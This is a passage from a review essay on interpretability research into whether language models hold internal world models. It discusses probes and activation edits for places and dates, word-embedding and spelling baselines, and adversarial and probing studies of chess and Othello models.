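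The same method worked less well for places, with a correlation of only 0.55 for longitude. The edits also had large side effects. Editing birth year also shifted the stated year of death, with a correlation of 0.68, which is reasonable given how long people live. But the average correlation across all untargeted properties was 0.58, so by this measure, editing longitude changed the stated longitude no more reliably than an average edit changed an untargeted property. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that part of what they found is a general direction for small and large numbers.

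El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, come closer to Davis's question because they tested comparisons. They asked versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 whether one person was born before another, then edited the activations for the second person. This flipped the answer much more often than a random edit did. They also asked Llama 3 which of two places has the higher latitude. A probe could predict latitude with an R² above 0.8, yet editing it had little more effect than a random edit. However, even without edits, the model got at most 56 percent of these questions right, where guessing would give 50. It may not have been comparing latitudes at all, which would explain why the edit had so little effect.

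Chen and colleagues made the most direct attempt to change a place's location in a model's activations. They adjusted GPT-Neo's activations for Tokyo until a probe's prediction shifted towards Buenos Aires. A separate classifier, which they had trained to name the country from the model's last layer, then gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower ones to Japan and China, but Japan still scored highest.

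Chen and colleagues also tested the model's own predictions, using sentences stating which country a city is in. Moving the activations towards the city's true location raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while moving them away from it cut accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero. They see this as proof that the model uses the location, and suggest that the gain was small because accuracy was already close to its best. But 80 steps in the wrong direction may also have damaged the activations in general. They report a comparison with random changes for the classifier but not for this test, so the drop in accuracy could have little to do with geography.

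Other experiments edit activations related to distance or position, but they don't edit a place's decoded location in a general language model. In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations for phrases like "two hundred miles from the city of" with those for "near the city of". This changed which cities Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, predicted next, but the edit concerns the wording of the distance. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) got a much cleaner result from a model trained only on routes through Manhattan. When they moved the encoded position to a junction beside the destination, the model made the turn that led from that junction to the destination.

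So far, editing a general language model's representation of a date reliably changes its output about dates, while editing its representation of a place has at best a weak or ambiguous effect. Time may be easier to test. Models often have to write a year, which is a single number, but texts seldom give a city's longitude. A place also differs from its neighbours in language, climate and much else that editing two coordinates doesn't change.

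Nobody seems to have directly repeated the 2023 study on models from 2025 or 2026 either. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, probing gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. It found signs of spatial organisation in the activations, but only after further training on descriptions of locations in Los Angeles and London, so it doesn't tell us what ordinary training produces.

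*GPSBench* (2026) gave 14 models coordinates and asked them what was there, without examining their activations. The models named the right country between 59 and 97 percent of the time, but the right city at most 23 percent of the time. These results are equally consistent with a coarse internal map and with a precise one that the models can't search by coordinates. The second is possible because the benchmark starts from coordinates, whereas the probes start from a place's name.

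## Do later tests point to a world model or only to readable features?

Marcus objected in 2023 that word statistics already contain rough geography, but nobody had measured how much of Llama-2's map those statistics could account for. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured this by repeating two of Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments with static word embeddings instead of a language model. Barenholtz used their lists of world places and historical figures and trained the same kind of probe on the same split of training and test names. For a name of several words, the probe generally received the average of the words' vectors.

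These probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the embeddings. On Llama-2-7B, Barenholtz's probes reached 0.88 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death, about the same as the published scores. So word statistics explain roughly half of the variation in location, and the Llama-2 probes explain much more.

The embeddings pick up location from words that have little to do with maps. The vectors of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", those of western places to the names of American universities, and those of southern places to "dengue".

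An average of word vectors can't distinguish places that share a name, such as Paris in France and Paris in Texas. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and the articles it shares links with. The table compares these representations on the names that have an article vector.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
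|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors do nearly as well as Llama-2 on dates. On places they match Pythia's R², but their median error is twice as large. R² squares the errors, so a few names placed on the wrong continent lower Pythia's score as much as moderate errors on most names lower the article vectors' score. R² alone therefore understates how much more precisely the language models place a typical name.

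Barenholtz doesn't regard the article vectors as a fair comparison with Llama-2. The right place or person is already identified for them, whereas Llama-2 has to infer it from the name, and they come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the lists. But they do show that fixed word associations can support most of the probe's performance once it is clear what the name refers to.

### Countries or a map?

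Barenholtz also calculated the score of a probe that predicts every place's coordinates as the average for its country. Its R² would be 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, both higher than Llama-2's. A score of 0.88 on the world list could therefore come from a model that only sorts places into countries, with some mistakes.

Within countries, the probes do much worse. The correlation between predicted and true latitude is 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe. For longitude, the correlations are 0.23 and 0.05. Barenholtz concludes that most of Llama-2's advantage comes from coarse sorting, which richer word associations would also improve.

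But another Barenholtz result suggests that Llama-2's activations contain more local detail than this. Barenholtz removed everything from them that a place's country could linearly predict, then trained a new probe on what was left. Its overall R² was close to zero because only 3 or 4 percent of the variation in coordinates is within countries. Yet the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, presumably because the original probe had to fit the whole world at once and so mostly fit the large differences between countries. When Barenholtz also removed what static embeddings could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. A linear probe therefore could not get most of this local information from averaged word vectors.

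Barenholtz then left whole continents out of the probes' training data, a harder version of Gurnee and Tegmark's test, which left out single countries. Every representation failed, with an R² below zero. Llama-2 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and a Llama-2 probe trained without the Americas had a median longitude error of 152 degrees there.

This failure is weaker evidence against a map than it seems. A probe trained on hardly any places in the western half of the Pacific-to-Atlantic range has to extrapolate a long way. If the model's arrangement of places is round, as later work suggests, a straight-line extrapolation from the other continents would miss the Americas however good the map was. Still, nobody can cite successful generalization to new continents as evidence for a map. The language models did slightly better on dates. When Barenholtz left out one of five historical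 periods at a time, Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero.

Barenholtz argues that accurate probes and generalization to new names don't establish that language models have internal models of the world, but doesn't claim that they lack them. The study tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B. It also averaged word vectors, which discards word order and so probably underestimates what word associations can do. The study can't show whether a model uses the information that probes recover.

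### How much does the spelling reveal?

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, used an even simpler baseline, the spelling of each name. Garg counted the two- to four-character sequences in each name and used several regression methods, some nonlinear, to predict the coordinates from these counts. Endings such as "-ville" or "-grad" help predict location because they are common in some parts of the world and rare in others.

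Spelling alone gave an R² of 0.61 for world places, 0.46 for US places and 0.33 for New York. To compare these with the published probes, Garg calculates what share of the remaining room for improvement each probe recovers:

share recovered = (score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. It is unknown for place names, so Garg sets it to 1. The largest Llama-2 model scored 0.911 on world places, which gives (0.911 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77. Across the three model sizes, the probes cover 63 to 77 percent of the gap between the baseline and this ceiling for world and US places. The true ceiling is probably below 1, which would raise these shares, but a better baseline would lower them.

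For New York, by contrast, the two smaller models score 0.219 and 0.237, below the baseline, and the 70B model's 0.359 is within the baseline's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). Many New York names contain a borough or a number, and the probes may be detecting only that. The improvement with model size that Gurnee and Tegmark saw on this list is therefore not evidence that larger models have a better map of the city.

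Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require that a world model be learned, meaning that no equally simple function could compute it from the input. Garg's baseline is directly relevant to this requirement. The world and US maps meet it, at least when the simple function uses only the spelling of the names. Static embeddings are a different test because they already contain information learned from billions of words. Their success means that a map can be learned without a deep network, not that it can be computed from the names alone.

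### Why word counts contain maps

Embeddings contain a map even though they have no access to an atlas. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived an explanation for this from how often words occur together.

Suppose three towns, A, B and C, lie in that order along a road. Texts mention neighbouring towns together more often than distant ones, so we might give each town an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with a neighbour, and 0.25 if the two are at opposite ends:

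| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

Word embedding methods compress a table like this into a few numbers per word. Karkada and colleagues build on a proof that those numbers come from the table's main eigenvectors, which are the patterns that the table only stretches when it multiplies them. One eigenvector here is (1, 0, −1):

table × (1, 0, −1) = (1 − 0.25, 0.5 − 0.5, 0.25 − 1) = 0.75 × (1, 0, −1)

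This pattern puts A at 1, B at 0 and C at −1, which is their order along the road. The table has one stronger eigenvector, about (1, 1.19, 1), but it mostly reflects what the three towns have in common. Once we subtract the average of the three vectors, (1, 0, −1) is the strongest pattern left. The table doesn't show which end of the road is north or how many kilometres apart the towns are, so a probe has to learn both from its training examples.

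With many more towns, the eigenvectors become waves along the road. The strongest ones vary slowly, and weaker ones add finer detail. Karkada and colleagues prove that a linear probe can recover positions from a limited number of these waves. They also predict the main patterns for the 48 contiguous US states from a model in which association depends only on distance. They find similar patterns in word embeddings and in a large language model's activations.

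The map doesn't depend only on how often the place names occur together. When the researchers deleted every co-occurrence of two months from their Wikipedia counts, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words like "ski" and "beach" also go with particular seasons, so the remaining counts were enough to restore the order. The researchers expect the same to hold for geography, since many words have regional associations.

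The theory's proofs apply to word embeddings, not transformers, which can also use context to work out which meaning of a word is intended. Real associations also depend on many things besides distance. Chen and colleagues compared the distances between countries in GPT-Neo's activations with their real distances and found an average rank correlation of only about 0.2.

Still, this account weakens the contrast between statistics and a world model, which Gurnee and Tegmark used to frame their study. People mention neighbouring towns together because the towns are close to each other, so the counts reflect geography, and so does any system that compresses them well. Barenholtz's result shows that static embeddings also have a rough map, not that Llama-2's map is an illusion. A system therefore needs very little to have a map. An embedding table can't use its map to plan a route or answer a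 question, so the more important question is what a language model does with its map.

Barenholtz suggests testing models on places where geography and word associations disagree. Réunion, for example, is a French department in the Indian Ocean. A model that relies on word associations should place it too close to Europe because of its links to French institutions, while a model with an accurate map should place it near Madagascar.

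### Can an opponent force a chess model into an illegal move?

In chess, researchers can check the world model against exact rules and use better baselines than a randomised network. For Othello, Garg used a baseline that recorded who placed each disc but ignored all the flips, and it got 80 percent of squares right. The linear probe for black and white did worse than this baseline, but the probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92 percent of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. Garg did not test a baseline like this for chess, where it might record which piece last arrived on each square.

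Balogh and Jelasity tested the models' behaviour instead. They trained 24 chess models with 86 million weights each, using six collections of games and four training methods. Two collections came from Karvonen's work: 16 million human games from Lichess and 8 million games by the Stockfish engine. The other four were one set of 500,000 high-quality games and three sets of random legal games.

They then had an opponent play White against each model in 1,000 games, each starting from a different 10-move opening in the training data. The strongest opponent chose the legal move that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. The opponent won if the model made an illegal move or wrongly predicted the end of the game.

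None of the models was sound, and most failed in nearly every game against this opponent. The model that did best in ordinary play made legal moves 99.98 percent of the time, yet it failed in 91 percent of games even when White moved at random. Many such failures happened only after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in training. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models have no abstract representation of the board independent of game length. But the models use the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each position in the text, and the vectors for later positions were untrained. Balogh and Jelasity also trained 24 models with the LLaMA design, which encodes position differently. Some of them could play legally beyond 150 moves, although these models were less sound overall.

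The ordinary next-token model trained on Lichess games is the most relevant to Karvonen's. It was among the most robust, and the strongest opponent beat it in a little under 40 percent of games. That opponent's win rate rose to 67 percent when games began with 20 random moves instead of familiar openings, and to 86 percent with 60.

These results help answer a question Karvonen left open. Karvonen suggested that a chess model plays badly after a random opening because it predicts the moves of weak players. This can't explain illegal moves, since even the weakest players in the training data never make them. At least part of the problem must be that the model represents the game less accurately in unfamiliar positions.

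Training a network directly on board positions doesn't remove this weakness. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) used 10 million human games to train several kinds of network to output the complete position after every move. On new human games, performance improved little beyond about 18 million weights. On random games of the same length, the designs still differed clearly at the largest size tested, about 43 million weights. Good results on human games can therefore hide errors in tracking the board.

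### Does the represented board influence the move?

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the board a probe recovers plays little causal role in most of their models. This seems to conflict with Karvonen's edits, which changed the model's moves as predicted 92 percent of the time. Balogh and Jelasity give four main reasons.

First, they built an opponent that chose moves to make the board probe as wrong as possible. This confused the probe, but it led the Lichess model into an error in only about 6 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for random moves. Second, they trained some models to predict the board and the next move together. The probes became almost perfect, but the models made no fewer illegal moves.

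Their third reason is that the probe and the move predictor seem to rely on different directions in the activations. For each, they calculated the gradient, the direction of change in the activations that would increase its error fastest. The two gradients were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity between 0 and 0.034, where 1 would mean the same direction. But the activations have 768 dimensions, and unrelated directions in a space that large are nearly always close to perpendicular. The similarity between two random directions typically differs from zero by about 1/√768, or 0.036. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) makes the same point about the random vectors it uses as controls. We would therefore expect near-perpendicular gradients by default, so they aren't evidence that training has kept the two apart. A model that had used the board could easily show the same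 result, because correcting one square would seldom favour the move that was played over all the other legal ones.

The fourth reason concerns the illegal moves that models made against the opponent that attacked the probe. The paper gives a ratio of 0.193 for the Lichess model, but the table's caption and the main text define this ratio in opposite ways. In the caption, it is the share of illegal moves that would have been legal on the board the probe recovered, while in the text it is the share that were illegal on that board too. Only the caption's definition fits the paper's conclusion, because it means the probe usually had the relevant squares right when the model broke the rules. It also fits the results for models trained jointly with a probe. Their probes were almost always right, so hardly any illegal moves should be legal on the boards they recovered, and the ratio for the jointly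 trained Lichess model is 0.023.

Even on that reading, a model could represent the board correctly, use that representation, and still break a rule. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors by type, and attempts to move a piece that couldn't move were among the most common in every model. The piece may be blocked, for instance, or its move may fail to stop a check. Such a mistake could come from representing the board wrongly or from having learned the rules poorly. Only moving a piece that isn't there, or one that belongs to the opponent, clearly points to a wrong representation of the board.

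The two studies also looked at different parts of the network. Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer, which feeds directly into the prediction step. By then the network has computed its move, and any remaining board information may be left over. Karvonen edited the middle layers, where later layers could still use the board information. Karvonen also changed the representation directly, without changing the moves in the game. An opponent can only change the moves, which affects everything in the network at once.

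Karvonen's edits are better evidence on whether a chess model uses its internal board, while Balogh and Jelasity's games are much better evidence on how reliable a model is. Their models can't apply the rules in every legal position. Editing the middle layers of these models during the games would show whether a wrong internal board causes the illegal moves.

### How the networks compute the board

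A network might also go wrong in strange positions because of how it works out the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong that Karvonen co-wrote, examined this in the Othello model and found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. Under one rule, if a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the discs on B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to belong to that player. This rule goes wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers then have to correct the mistake.

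The post also looked at how the model gets from the board to legal moves. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal. For about three quarters of them, the researchers found a neuron in one of three layers that almost perfectly detected either the pattern or a group of patterns allowing the same move. Their best guess was that the model has only such rules, although they couldn't rule out that it also has a compact algorithm.

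Readers of the post questioned how much we can infer from this about the model's understanding. Replaying a game one move at a time takes up to 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers, so it must do much of the work in parallel. One reader pointed out that even an ordinary program for finding legal moves would look like a mass of local checks if it ran in parallel. A network can therefore represent the board accurately without computing it as a person would.

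Mei proposes an algorithm that a GPT-2-style transformer trained on records of chess games may use to compute the board. If chess models also rely on local rules that usually hold, an opponent searching for illegal moves may be finding the positions where those rules fail. Nobody seems to have traced one of Balogh and Jelasity's illegal moves back through the network to check.
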